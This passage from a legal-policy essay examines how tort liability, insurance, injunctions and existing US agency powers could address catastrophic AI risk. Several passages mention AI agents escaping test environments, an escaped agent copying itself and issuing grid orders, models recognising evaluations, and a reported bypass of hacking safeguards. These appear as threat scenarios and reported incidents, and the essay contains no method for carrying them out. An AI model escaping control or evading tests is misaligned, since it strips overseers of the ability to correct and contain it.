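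van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, see some value in requiring cover beyond what a developer could pay itself. They warn, however, that insurers usually cap their own liability and may find unprecedented catastrophes impossible to price. They also cite doubts about how closely insurers monitor their customers. Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, argues that wider liability makes sense only where someone can reduce the remaining risk and someone can insure it. He would not make AI financial advisers pay for their clients' market losses, because a falling market hits everybody at once. An AI catastrophe could hit an insurer's customers together in the same way.

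In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, forthcoming in the *Fordham Law Review*, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff look to cybersecurity for lessons. Ramakrishnan cites them for a view broadly similar to his own, that liability cannot be the main safeguard against highly dangerous AI. Cyber insurers have also cut back their cover for some of the largest losses. In 2022 Lloyd's of London told insurers in its market to exclude the most damaging state-backed cyberattacks from their cyber policies. A law on AI insurance would have to forbid such exclusions, and insurers might then refuse to sell any cover.

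An insurer would charge nothing to cover extinction itself, since nobody would be left to make a claim. Weil's scheme also requires the policy to cover punitive damages, but some states, including California, do not allow people to insure against those.

### Two ways that liability can increase the danger

If a developer tests whether its model can help design a virus, a claimant may later show the results to a jury. The test could count as evidence of care, but it could also prove that the company knew about the danger, which might lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan thinks this gives companies a reason not to look for risks, or not to write down what they find. Makers of chemicals and cars have the same incentive, but regulators can order them to run tests and disclose hazards. The incentive matters more for AI because much of the expertise needed to discover the risks is inside the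 companies.

In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues listed strict liability as one possible solution, since developers would then have less to fear from evidence of carelessness. Ramakrishnan now thinks strict liability might make things worse. Attacks are harder to trace to open-weight models, so a developer that wants to avoid paying damages has a reason to choose that riskier release. Under negligence, the reckless release would at least count against the developer.

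The other perverse effect appears after an accident. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion expects to lose a $50 billion lawsuit in two years. Rushing out a new model gives it a one-in-ten chance of earning $100 billion, but will probably injure more people. The owners lose everything if the company waits but may keep something if it rushes, and any new victims will join the creditors it cannot pay in full. Ramakrishnan calls this gambling for resurrection. A negligence rule weakens the temptation a little, because further recklessness could turn the jury against the company. Weil's punitive damages could strengthen it, since they would threaten a developer with ruin just after one of its systems had proved dangerous.

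Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that fail to investigate and disclose harms, or make directors personally liable after a catastrophe if the company had not hired independent investigators. He doubts these changes would be enough.

Another risk is that people sue the wrong defendant. *Litigating Catastrophe* argues that lawsuits tend to reduce catastrophic risk when no regulatory scheme covers the risk, the defendant creates it, and the claim addresses its underlying cause. Under the opposite conditions, lawsuits may make the risk worse. By this reasoning, suing a developer over a leaky test environment seems useful, but suing a laboratory that tests other companies' models for danger might make it stop testing.

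### Whether tort law should lead or fill gaps

Van der Merwe and colleagues think that tort law should fill gaps until regulators have proper powers, and support them afterwards. Courts can adapt to new technology case by case, and companies may find it harder to influence many courts than one agency. But tort law cannot make a company care about damage it could not pay for, and cases often take years to decide. Tort law also relies on companies to judge their own risks, and the first company to release a dangerous model may be the one that most underestimated the danger.

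Weil replied three months later that liability should be the main instrument. He argues that regulators know less about frontier models than the laboratories do and are best at enforcing precautions that people already understand, but nobody yet knows how to make highly capable systems reliably safe. A developer that expects to pay for the risks it creates has a reason to search for better precautions, or to delay a release until they exist. Weil would have legislatures announce the liability rules in advance because courts are slow, and would require insurance because developers may be overconfident. He does not oppose regulation, but wants any new statute to specify that compliance does not block lawsuits.

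Others think both sides would move too early. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) responds to the law scholar Kevin Frazier, who argues that norms for AI are too unsettled for courts to apply tort law and that differing state rules would hurt small developers.

Ramakrishnan has changed his emphasis. In a *Wall Street Journal* article in September 2024, he wrote that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared, and that the United States should build on tort law. By 2026 he wrote that such capabilities were emerging and that developers needed a legal duty to investigate and reduce risks, with independent checks.

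His later position is more convincing for existential risks. Weil is right that regulators would also have to estimate the danger, and probably with less information than a jury would have after an accident. But a regulator can require a secure test environment without putting an exact price on extinction, waiting for a warning incident, or needing a developer that could pay damages. Weil's case is stronger for the much larger number of harms that a developer could pay for.

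### What legislatures did about nuclear accidents

Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s, since a reactor accident could do more damage than an operator could pay for. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to buy insurance and limited their liability. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) reports that the limit is the maximum insurance available to the industry. This arrangement should help victims collect quickly, but it does not limit the damage an accident could do. International conventions signed in Paris in 1960 and Vienna in 1963 also combine compulsory insurance with limits on liability. They make the operator strictly liable and generally protect its suppliers from claims.

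Kierans and colleagues also report that nuclear operators are liable for harm done by third parties if the operators' security was inadequate. A similar rule for AI developers would help victims in the weapon case. Kierans and colleagues think a cap on liability could persuade developers to accept stricter safety and documentation standards in return.

Weil objects that the nuclear model is designed to compensate victims, not to prevent disasters. A cap on liability weakens deterrence. If the law limited the $100 billion developer's liability to $10 billion, the $1 billion precaution would save it $50 million instead of $500 million. The nuclear system therefore depends on safety regulators, and Weil points out that they know how to make a reactor safe, whereas nobody can write equivalent rules for highly capable AI. Regulation can fail for reactors too, and Kierans and colleagues cite research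 which found that the way Japan's nuclear industry was governed before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

Courts could not have built the nuclear system by extending tort law, because a judge deciding one accident claim cannot make a whole industry buy insurance or commit public money to future victims. Courts could not put all of Weil's programme in place either. He thinks state courts could adopt strict liability and his form of punitive damages themselves, but he writes that compulsory insurance and a safety fund paid for partly by punitive damages would require legislation. A credible announcement of the liability rules before the first disaster would also require legislation.

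## Asking a court to stop AI development before harm occurs

People could ask a court for an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it, instead of waiting to claim damages. A judge can grant one before anybody suffers harm, even against a company that could never pay for the disaster. In September 2026, as more heads of AI companies called their own technology a threat to humanity, Kang (2026) asked in the legal news service Law360 whether anyone could "sue to stop it before disaster strikes", which a lawyer in Hawaii had already tried to do.

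### What a judge needs before granting an injunction

A claimant in an American federal court must have standing, meaning a personal stake in the dispute. She must show that she has suffered a concrete injury or is about to, that the defendant's conduct causes it, and that a court order would probably remedy it. If she cannot show all three, the judge must dismiss the suit without deciding whether the defendant did anything wrong.

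She also needs a legal claim, such as negligence or nuisance. A judge cannot ban something merely because it is dangerous.

A permanent injunction comes at the end of a case, which may take years. A claimant who needs an order sooner can ask for a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the trial, or a temporary restraining order, which usually lasts only days or weeks. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a dispute about naval sonar and whales, the Supreme Court set out the test for a preliminary injunction. The claimant must show that she is likely to win at trial, that she is likely to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, that the balance of hardships favours her, and that the order is in the public interest. The lower courts had accepted a "possibility" of irreparable harm, which the Supreme Court thought too lenient.

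Federal claimants normally have to post security too, in case the order turns out to be wrong. Judges can set a low amount in public interest cases, but full security for pausing a large AI developer could reach billions of dollars.

Extinction is irreparable, so the dispute in court will mostly be about whether it is "likely". A case about an immediate threat went very differently. In April 2026, a California state judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account locked for about three weeks, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). His former girlfriend said she was in immediate danger from him. This appears to be the stalking suit over an account that OpenAI had allegedly restored after flagging it. She could name the man who threatened her and describe what he had already done, and the order placed almost no burden on OpenAI.

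### Hunt v. OpenAI

Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI safety advocate, sued OpenAI in the federal court in Honolulu on 6 May 2025, representing himself. He had spent two years trying to get AI safety legislation through Hawaii's legislature. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, he explained that he wanted a pause, not a permanent ban. OpenAI would have to keep its products out of Hawaii until it adopted a list of safety measures, several of which it had once promised or recommended itself. It would have to:

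- devote 20% of its resources to safety research and to alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the aims people intend
- follow the safety framework in its own essay "Planning for AGI and Beyond"
- restore meaningful oversight of the company
- guard against the use of its models to manipulate elections
- protect Hawaii's cultural and natural resources

Hunt brought five claims under state law. Three concerned ChatGPT as a product: defective design, failure to warn and negligent design. The other two were based on public nuisance and the public trust doctrine, under which Hawaii's constitution requires the state to conserve its natural resources.

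OpenAI replied that Hunt had no sufficient injury and that his complaints were really about policy. It also argued that nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product, according to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025). Hunt answered that Hawaii's courts already had the right legal framework. MLex's *OpenAI's motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments should be denied* (2025) reports that he cited a 2024 settlement of a climate suit by young people against the state.

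On 17 September 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the complaint in *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc.* (2025) for lack of standing. A threatened injury must be "certainly impending", and the court found Hunt's too speculative because he alleged that AI "could" disrupt jobs, "may" misrepresent Hawaiian culture and had the "potential" to worsen inequality. The court also found the alleged injury too vague to be concrete, and found that Hunt had not shown that AI threatened him any differently from other residents of Hawaii. He pointed to his expertise in AI safety, but the court held that expertise does not give anyone a personal stake.

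The court also could not see how the proposed remedy, excluding OpenAI from Hawaii, would prevent the harm, because competitors could go on offering similar systems there. Hunt cited *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the Supreme Court let a state challenge the federal government's failure to regulate greenhouse gases even though regulation would solve only part of the problem. The Hawaii court replied that Congress had specifically authorised that kind of challenge, whereas no statute gave Hunt a similar right.

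The court permanently rejected the public trust claim because the doctrine binds the state, not private companies. Hunt had until 8 October to amend the other four claims. The court did not rule on OpenAI's argument that regulating AI is a "political question" that judges must leave to elected officials.

The court also did not rule on a restraining order. Hunt had filed a motion for one with his original complaint, but that motion lapsed when he replaced the complaint two weeks later. He asked for the order again in the new complaint, but the rules required a separate motion.

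He seems to have corrected this in October. *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that a claimant in the Honolulu court had filed an amended complaint and asked for an injunction, and that on 9 October the judge told OpenAI to respond. The article does not name the case, but the court and dates match. *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that within a week OpenAI repeated its main arguments, that the feared harms lay in the future and that excluding one company from Hawaii would not cure them. That appears to be the last reported step in the case.

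### Whether a stronger case could get further

The court examined harms concerning jobs, tourism, culture and misinformation. Hunt's complaint also described experts' warnings about extreme risks, but the court never decided whether a credible risk of being killed by AI could support standing.

Federal precedent leaves some room for suits over harm that has not yet occurred. The Supreme Court has sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of injury instead of requiring that the injury be certainly impending. In 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington let an environmental group challenge a rule on methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, after an expert estimated that two to four of the group's nearly half a million members would develop skin cancer as a result. The Supreme Court has also held that a widely shared injury can support standing if it is concrete, and dying in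 a pandemic is a concrete injury to each person who dies.

But the pesticide expert could calculate the number of cancers from the known effects of ultraviolet light. Estimates of extinction from AI are mostly informed guesses, so a judge could reasonably find that they do not establish a substantial risk from one company's product.

The remedy is easier to improve. An order to halt a dangerous test in San Francisco might protect people in Hawaii from an agent escaping during the test, whereas keeping ChatGPT out of Hawaii would not. Competitors would still pose a danger, but the total risk would be lower. Suppose five developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Stopping one would reduce the total risk from about 4.9% to about 3.9%, assuming the other four do not speed up to take its customers.

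Past victims also have difficulty getting federal injunctions. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the police had put a man in a chokehold during a traffic stop, and the Supreme Court held that he could not get an order against chokeholds without showing that the police would probably choke *him* again. Hugging Face would likewise have to show that OpenAI's agents were likely to return to its systems. OpenAI's admission that it lost control of agents more than 80 times would help show that more agents will escape, but not that Hugging Face will be the target.

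These limits apply to government too. In April 2026 the same federal court dismissed a suit by the United States to stop Hawaii from suing fossil fuel companies. The Hawaii Department of the Attorney General, which was on the winning side, reported in *News Release 2026-17* (2026) that the court held the federal government lacked standing because its feared injury was hypothetical.

State courts do not have to follow the federal standing rules, and some are more generous. Hunt relied on Hawaii Supreme Court decisions that, he said, count expertise and long involvement in a public issue towards standing. He might have done better in a Hawaii state court, but he would still have had to prove one of his claims.

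### The suits against particle colliders

In March 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in a Honolulu court to stop the European laboratory CERN from switching on the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring beneath the French-Swiss border. They feared that its collisions might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth, or "strangelets", hypothetical particles that might turn all the matter they touched into more strangelets. Wagner had already failed to stop a smaller collider at Brookhaven, on Long Island.

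In *Sancho v. Department of Energy*, the plaintiffs tried to stop the Large Hadron Collider, which they feared would destroy the Earth, under a statute that requires environmental studies of "major federal actions". The judge held that the United States' $531 million contribution was not a major federal action because it was less than a tenth of the collider's cost and gave the government no control over the machine. In 2010, when the collider was already running, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal for lack of standing. It held that "speculative fear of future harm" is not an injury and that, in any case, the lack of an American environmental study would not be what caused the Earth's destruction.

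In 2010, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court also rejected a complaint about the collider. It reasoned that a claimant must explain how the experiment might cause harm, even when the feared harm is the destruction of the Earth, and that a general distrust of physics does not meet this requirement.

None of these courts examined the science. In "The Black Hole Case" (*Tennessee Law Review*, 2009), the law professor Eric Johnson asked what a judge should do in a similar case that required it. The judge could not check the physics, and nearly everyone who could was a particle physicist with a stake in the experiment. Weighing harms against benefits would not help much either, since the loss of the whole planet outweighs almost any benefit, even when its probability is tiny.

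Johnson answered that judges are used to evaluating people and institutions, so they should examine how the experts had concluded that the collider was safe. He suggested looking for weak theoretical foundations, mistakes in the scientific work, credulity or neglect among the people responsible, and bias. His evidence included changes in the safety argument over time. In 1999 physicists argued that colliders were far too weak to make black holes. New theories then suggested that the Large Hadron Collider might make one every second, and physicists argued instead that any black holes would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, which nobody had ever observed. By 2008 the main argument relied on cosmic rays, which strike dense stars with even more energy than the collider produces. If those collisions made dangerous black holes, the stars would not have survived.

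A judge who saw scientists repeatedly change their argument for safety would have reason to doubt the precision of any probability they claimed, even though their conclusion may still have been right. In "Probing the Improbable", Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explain that if a calculation puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but one calculation in a thousand contains a serious error, the possibility of error matters far more than the calculated risk.

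### What carries over to AI

Johnson's questions apply well to AI developers, and a judge could ask them without advanced mathematics. No accepted theory predicts what a large model will do in a new situation. Safety tests can mislead because models often recognise when they are being tested. Companies test their own models and profit from releasing them. In its 2026 suit against OpenAI, Florida alleges that the company ignored its own scientists' warnings, broke up safety teams and rushed out its GPT-4o model without enough review. A court that found this true would have grounds to distrust OpenAI's assurances, even if it could not judge the model itself.

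Experts disagree sharply about whether AI could cause extinction, and some of the people giving warnings run AI companies. By 2008, in contrast, physicists overwhelmingly thought the collider was safe, and cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions in nature for billions of years. There is no comparable natural evidence for AI. The German court's demand for an explanation of how the harm could happen is also easier to meet for AI, at least for loss of control, because AI agents have already escaped from tests.

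An order against AI development would be much harder to design than one against CERN, which had one machine that its operators could switch off. Stopping one AI developer would reduce the danger only slightly, so an effective order would have to cover many developers in several countries. An order to "stop AI development" is also too vague to enforce. A judge would have to decide whether it covered a small improvement to an existing model, or a hospital retraining one to read scans.

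### Public nuisance and Florida's complaint

A state attorney general can avoid some of the obstacles that defeated Hunt. A private person who sues over a public nuisance must usually show a special injury, different in kind from the harm to the rest of the community, and nobody has such an injury if the threat is extinction. An attorney general does not have to show one because she sues on the community's behalf.

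On 1 June 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in state court. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains ten counts, including deceptive practices, negligence, defective design and public nuisance, which it defines as "any annoyance to the community or harm to public health". It alleges that ChatGPT helped mass shooters, encouraged suicides and addicted children. The state asks for money and for court orders to end the nuisance.

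In its count on defective design, Florida alleges that OpenAI and Altman knew that ChatGPT could cause harm, "including—according to them—the extinction of humanity", and released it anyway. The complaint's next paragraph begins "More immediately" and returns to suicide, violence and addiction. That is probably good advocacy, because a jury can examine those injuries.

The remedies are correspondingly modest. Florida wants OpenAI to stop its allegedly unfair and deceptive practices, warn users of risks, and stop collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' knowledge and consent. It also wants civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. None of these remedies would halt the training of a more dangerous model. The complaint also concerns practices in Florida, so a court order might do as little about an escape in California as Hunt's order would have. California's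 nuisance suit over the Hugging Face breach is better placed to address one, because OpenAI has its headquarters there.

A future complaint could ask a court to stop AI development before harm occurs. In 1981 the Illinois Supreme Court considered a hazardous waste site above an abandoned coal mine in the village of Wilsonville. Experts said the ground might sink and let the chemicals leak or explode. The court ordered the company to close the site and remove the waste without waiting for that to happen. It required a high probability of harm, but one judge, Howard Ryan, wrote separately that a lower probability should be enough when the possible harm is severe. On Ryan's view, a court could act on a risk of mass death well below 50%.

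Other state courts have been much less receptive to nuisance claims. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million award against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, partly because a manufacturer does not control a lawful product after selling it. That reasoning would help a developer in the weapon case, where a customer misuses the model, especially if the developer had published the model's parameters. It would help less in the control case, because a company running a test still controls the computers and can turn them off. Nuisance also fits the dependence case poorly, because the harm comes from thousands of separate decisions by businesses and officials to use AI.

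### Extinction risk as evidence in Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI shows another way extinction can come up in court. Musk, who co-founded the company, alleged that Altman and another founder, Greg Brockman, had pretended to share his concerns about AI so that he would fund a nonprofit, and had then turned it into a business. The danger from AI mattered to the case mainly because guarding against it was part of what the founders had allegedly promised.

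On 4 March 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) refused Musk a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers thought his $97.4 billion bid for control of OpenAI's nonprofit arm undermined his claim of irreparable harm, PYMNTS reported. But she offered an early trial on part of the case because of the public interest and the "potential for harm if a conversion contrary to law occurred", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She was referring to harm from an unlawful conversion rather than from a dangerous model.

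Before the trial, OpenAI asked the court to exclude testimony from Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who has warned for years about losing control of AI. The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court* reports that the company's lawyers called his views "dystopian", "speculative" and "alarmist". They also argued that fears of AI companies racing at the expense of safety were irrelevant to the case. The Midas Project, a campaign group, pointed out that Altman and Russell had both signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and that OpenAI's own charter warns of such a race.

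Federal courts require expert evidence to be relevant as well as reliable. The Midas Project had a good answer to the charge of alarmism, since OpenAI's chief executive had signed the same warning. OpenAI's objection about relevance was stronger. The founders' promises might show that they worried about extinction in 2015, but a jury could learn that from their emails and the charter, without an expert's opinion on whether the worry was correct. In a suit to stop a dangerous test, Russell's evidence would address the central question, so a judge would have much less reason to exclude it.

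On 18 May 2026 a jury found against Musk in his $150 billion case against OpenAI and Sam Altman, the NY Daily Record (2026) reports. The jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The outcome did not settle any question about the danger of AI. Musk said he would appeal.

### Whether developers' own warnings help

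Hunt relied heavily on Altman's statements, including a 2015 prediction that AI would "most likely" bring about the end of the world. Hunt conceded in Scientific American that Altman was probably joking in 2015, but the 2023 statement on extinction was serious.

A claimant can generally use a company's own statements against it in court. OpenAI's warnings would make it hard for the company to argue that nobody could have foreseen a catastrophe, which matters in negligence. They would also distinguish an AI case from *Sancho*, where the laboratory's scientists insisted that their machine was safe. However, the warnings are not purely admissions, because saying that a product could end the world also promotes it as powerful.

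Such statements are much less useful for establishing standing. In Hunt's case, OpenAI won even though it did not appear to dispute that AI carries certain risks. A statement that AI might one day cause extinction does not show that a particular model is likely to injure a particular person soon. An internal report that a model had twice broken out of its test environment, and that the company planned to run the same test again next week, would be far better evidence. As with damages claims, though, companies might write fewer such reports if courts used them this way.

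### Whether courts should wait for an injury

Judges have good reasons to be cautious. They must decide a preliminary injunction quickly, using only the evidence the two sides produce, and a mistaken order could delay valuable research or let a more reckless developer take the lead. If a small chance of enormous harm were always enough, a claimant could stop a vaccine trial by describing a sufficiently frightening outcome. Another claimant might seek the opposite order because AI could prevent the next pandemic. Elected legislators can compare such risks and set rules for a whole industry. The Hawaii court quoted a California judge who had dismissed an earlier suit over AI's risks to humanity and told the claimants that they were in "a court of law, not a town hall meeting".

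But the federal test works badly for a harm that nobody can repair. It requires the injury to be close to certain before a court will hear the case, and any earlier claim is speculative. In the control case, the injury may become that certain only after the agent has copied itself to computers that no order can reach, which is too late for a useful remedy. Courts can tolerate this problem with ordinary dangers because a victim who fails to get an injunction can still claim damages afterwards.

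The arguments for caution are convincing against an order to stop AI development in general, but much weaker against a narrow order about a specific hazard. If California showed that a developer was about to repeat a hacking test in an environment from which agents had already escaped, a judge could order the company to disconnect that environment from the internet until an independent expert had checked it. The delay might last a few weeks, and the order would address the danger directly. The judge could appoint the expert and would not need to estimate the probability of extinction. State nuisance law could probably support such an order already. A private citizen would have much more trouble getting it, particularly in federal court, unless a legislature gave citizens a right to enforce specific safety duties, as Congress had given the challengers in *Massachusetts v. EPA* a right to sue.

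## Finding powers that governments already hold

A government agency does not need standing, and some agencies can issue an order before any court hears the matter. But an agency has only the powers that a statute gives it, however serious the danger. Suppose a developer plans to repeat a hacking test from which its agents have already escaped, and officials want to inspect the test environment or stop the test. They have to find a statute that authorizes that specific act and anticipate how the developer's lawyers would challenge their reading of it.

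*A Roadmap for Regulating High-Risk AI Under Existing US Law* (Klarman and Conner, 2024) describes a search for existing powers across the whole federal government. Klarman and Conner's organisations, Governing for Impact and the Center for American Progress, found more than 80 steps that officials could take without new legislation. Many of their examples protect workers, borrowers and people claiming benefits, but powers over a dangerous training run are much harder to find. Klarman and Conner accept that the steps would not be enough on their own.

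### Unfair and deceptive practices

The Federal Trade Commission enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and the benefits do not outweigh it. Because likely injury is enough, the commission can act before anyone gets hurt. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the commission treat a hotel chain's careless data security as unfair, even though the ban does not mention computers. In several settlements the commission has also made companies delete algorithms they built with improperly obtained data. A comparable order could require a developer to take a leaky test environment offline.

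The weakest point is the word "consumers", because an agent that escapes from an internal test may harm people who have never bought anything from the developer. Deception is easier to prove if the developer had advertised its tests as secure, but it could avoid the next case by making fewer such claims. Orders must also be specific. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an order telling a medical laboratory to keep its data reasonably secure, because it did not specify what the laboratory had to do. A court would probably uphold an order to disconnect one test from the internet, but not an order to keep models under control. The commission's 2026 inquiry into AI developers may show how far it wants to take these powers.

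### Emergency powers and the tariff ruling

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 looks much stronger. The President must first declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from outside the United States. He may then "investigate", "regulate" and "prevent or prohibit" transactions involving property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Klarman and Conner mention freezing assets and restricting transactions among the tools a government could use against AI technologies contributing to a crisis.

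In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that IEEPA does not authorize the president to impose tariffs. President Trump had relied on the words "regulate" and "importation" in the statute to put tariffs on imports from all of the country's trading partners. Six justices held that those two words, which are 16 words apart, "cannot bear such weight". None of the nine verbs in the provision concerns raising revenue. When Congress grants a power to impose tariffs, it says so explicitly and usually limits the power, and no earlier president had found such a power in IEEPA.

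Chief Justice John Roberts and two other justices also applied the major questions doctrine, the rule behind *West Virginia v. EPA*, and refused to exempt emergency statutes from it. Roberts wrote that a statute does not grant every major power just because it deals with major problems. That reasoning would weaken a president's argument that, because extinction is the greatest danger of all, an emergency statute must allow whatever would prevent it. But the other three justices in the majority thought ordinary interpretation was enough to decide the case, so this part of the opinion had only three votes.

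The ruling still leaves room for an order about AI. Prohibiting a transaction is different from taxing it, and the Act uses the word "prohibit". The Court also described blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as things presidents already do under the Act. *Trade Regulation by Emergency* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) calls the holding "narrow, but significant".

The foreign element is the bigger problem. If an escaped agent were running on a foreign company's servers and buying services from American firms, an order forbidding those firms to deal with it would fit the text fairly well. An order to halt a training run by an American company on American computers would not fit. Large developers have foreign investors, but the threat would still come from within the United States. The government could argue that foreign spies might steal the model, though that would justify better security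 more than a halt. The Act also exempts the import and export of "informational materials", and federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. A developer would argue that the exemption covers a model's parameters, and perhaps its answers.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President put defence contracts ahead of other work and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" to promote national defence. On a bold reading, he could allocate a developer's computers to defence work, leaving too few for a dangerous training run. But Congress designed this power to get things made. To use it to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the President must first find that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and the danger posed by a model does not make computers scarce.

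The Act's provisions on information are a better fit, because they let the President demand reports and inspect premises. The Biden administration relied on them in its 2023 executive order on AI. The following January, Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that developers would have to start sending the government their safety test results. The duty applied directly to training, since it covered models still in development. It was open to challenge because tests of a commercial model may not have had enough to do with national defence, a question no court ever decided. Trump revoked Biden's order on the first day of his second term, and his administration dropped the duty to share test results, according to América TeVé's *Fundadores de empresas de IA y capitalistas de riesgo celebran exhorto*.

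Grabow complains in *The Defense Production Act* (2026) that administrations of both parties have subsidised favoured industries under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". Those precedents could help an official who wanted to use the Act for AI safety.

### Export controls

On 12 June 2026 the Department of Commerce used export law to restrict two AI models, which led Anthropic to take them off the market. The department's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before sharing Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5 with any foreign national anywhere in the world, according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic thought officials were worried about a way round the safeguards that kept Fable 5 from certain hacking tasks. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic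 disabled both models for everyone because it could not reliably check its users' nationalities in real time. The department lifted the controls eighteen days later, according to a notice quoted by Willison (2026).

The letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. Under the Act, officials must identify these technologies through a process that includes public comment, and it is unclear whether they did so for the two models. Anthropic said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*. But a company would struggle to challenge such a letter because Congress exempted most decisions under the Act from the usual court review.

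An export order does not stop training. A developer could keep building and testing the model with American staff. If it could verify its customers' citizenship, it could also keep selling the model in the United States, where an attacker might also live. Current export rules generally exclude technology that is already published, which helps anyone who releases an open-weight model. Still, no other power discussed here has withdrawn a frontier model from the American market.

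### Pathogens and made-to-order DNA

In the weapon case, the oldest controls apply to the attacker. Federal law requires anyone who possesses, uses or transfers certain listed pathogens and toxins to register, and officials can inspect their laboratories. A developer whose model explains how to make a virus does not possess one under any ordinary reading of "possess".

The law also leaves a gap between the AI model and the laboratory, in the sale of made-to-order DNA. Somebody could try to buy pieces of a dangerous virus from commercial suppliers and assemble them. Many suppliers screen their orders and customers. A federal framework issued in 2024 encouraged screening by asking federally funded scientists to buy only from suppliers that screen, but a buyer with private money could still use one that doesn't. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise the framework.

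A health official looking for a stronger power might try the Public Health Service Act of 1944, which authorises regulations "necessary to prevent" the spread of communicable diseases between states. In 2021 the Supreme Court refused to let the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention use this provision to stop landlords evicting tenants during the Covid pandemic. The Court read the general words in light of the list that follows them, which includes inspection, fumigation and the destruction of infected articles. Compulsory screening of DNA orders resembles inspection far more than a ban on evictions does, so a regulation requiring it would have a reasonable chance in court. Screening would also work whichever AI model the attacker had used. A regulation requiring chatbots to refuse questions about virology would be much harder to defend, because a conversation is only remotely connected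 to an infected article.

### Regulators of power, banking and medicine

A power company that let its last engineer retire might have broken an existing rule. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves reliability standards for the high-voltage grid and can order the industry's standards body to write new ones. An existing standard requires certified operators in the main control rooms, and the certificates go to people. But the statute excludes local distribution, so a company that only delivers electricity to homes and shops would answer to state regulators instead.

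Suppose the company's agent copied itself elsewhere and kept issuing switching orders. The Secretary of Energy can issue emergency orders to grid operators once the President has declared a grid security emergency, which can arise from a "malicious act using electronic communication". The agent's orders are electronic communication, but it is uncertain whether they are malicious if no human meant any harm. The same difficulty protects OpenAI from a hacking charge. The provision's purpose favours the Secretary, because the grid needs protection regardless of what anyone intended, and an emergency order does not label anyone a criminal. The Secretary could then order the company to disconnect the agent, though the company might not be able to keep supplying power without it.

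The Bank Service Company Act lets bank regulators examine an outside firm that performs certain services for a bank, including bookkeeping, statistical work and "similar functions", as if the bank were doing the work itself. A regulator could plausibly use this power to inspect an AI developer whose model handled a bank's accounts, but the inspection could cover only that service. Klarman and Conner go further and propose that regulators designate the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google as systemically important "financial market utilities", which would put them under Federal Reserve supervision. The statute defines such a utility as someone who runs a system for transferring, clearing or settling payments or other financial transactions. A company that rents computers to the operators of such a system fits that definition marginally at best.

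The Food and Drug Administration regulates software as a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating disease. The agency can demand evidence before a sale and order a recall afterwards. A firm that retrains a general-purpose model to read scans and sells it to hospitals falls under this rule. The original developer usually does not, because it sells the model for general use and claims no medical purpose.

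These three regulators have power over the use of embedded AI but almost none over its training. They come closer than any court to addressing the dependence case. Each could require the firms it supervises to prove, say once a year, that they can work for a week without their AI systems. But a bank regulator has no reason to ask how many hospitals rely on the same model as the banks, and most offices and households have no such regulator.

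### European product-safety law

The European Union imposes a more general safety duty on companies than any that American officials can enforce. Since December 2024, its General Product Safety Regulation has required companies to sell consumers only safe products, whether or not a more specific rule exists. When authorities judge safety, they can consider a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities", and they must take account of the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is not a reason to delay action. National authorities can order a company to withdraw or recall a dangerous product.

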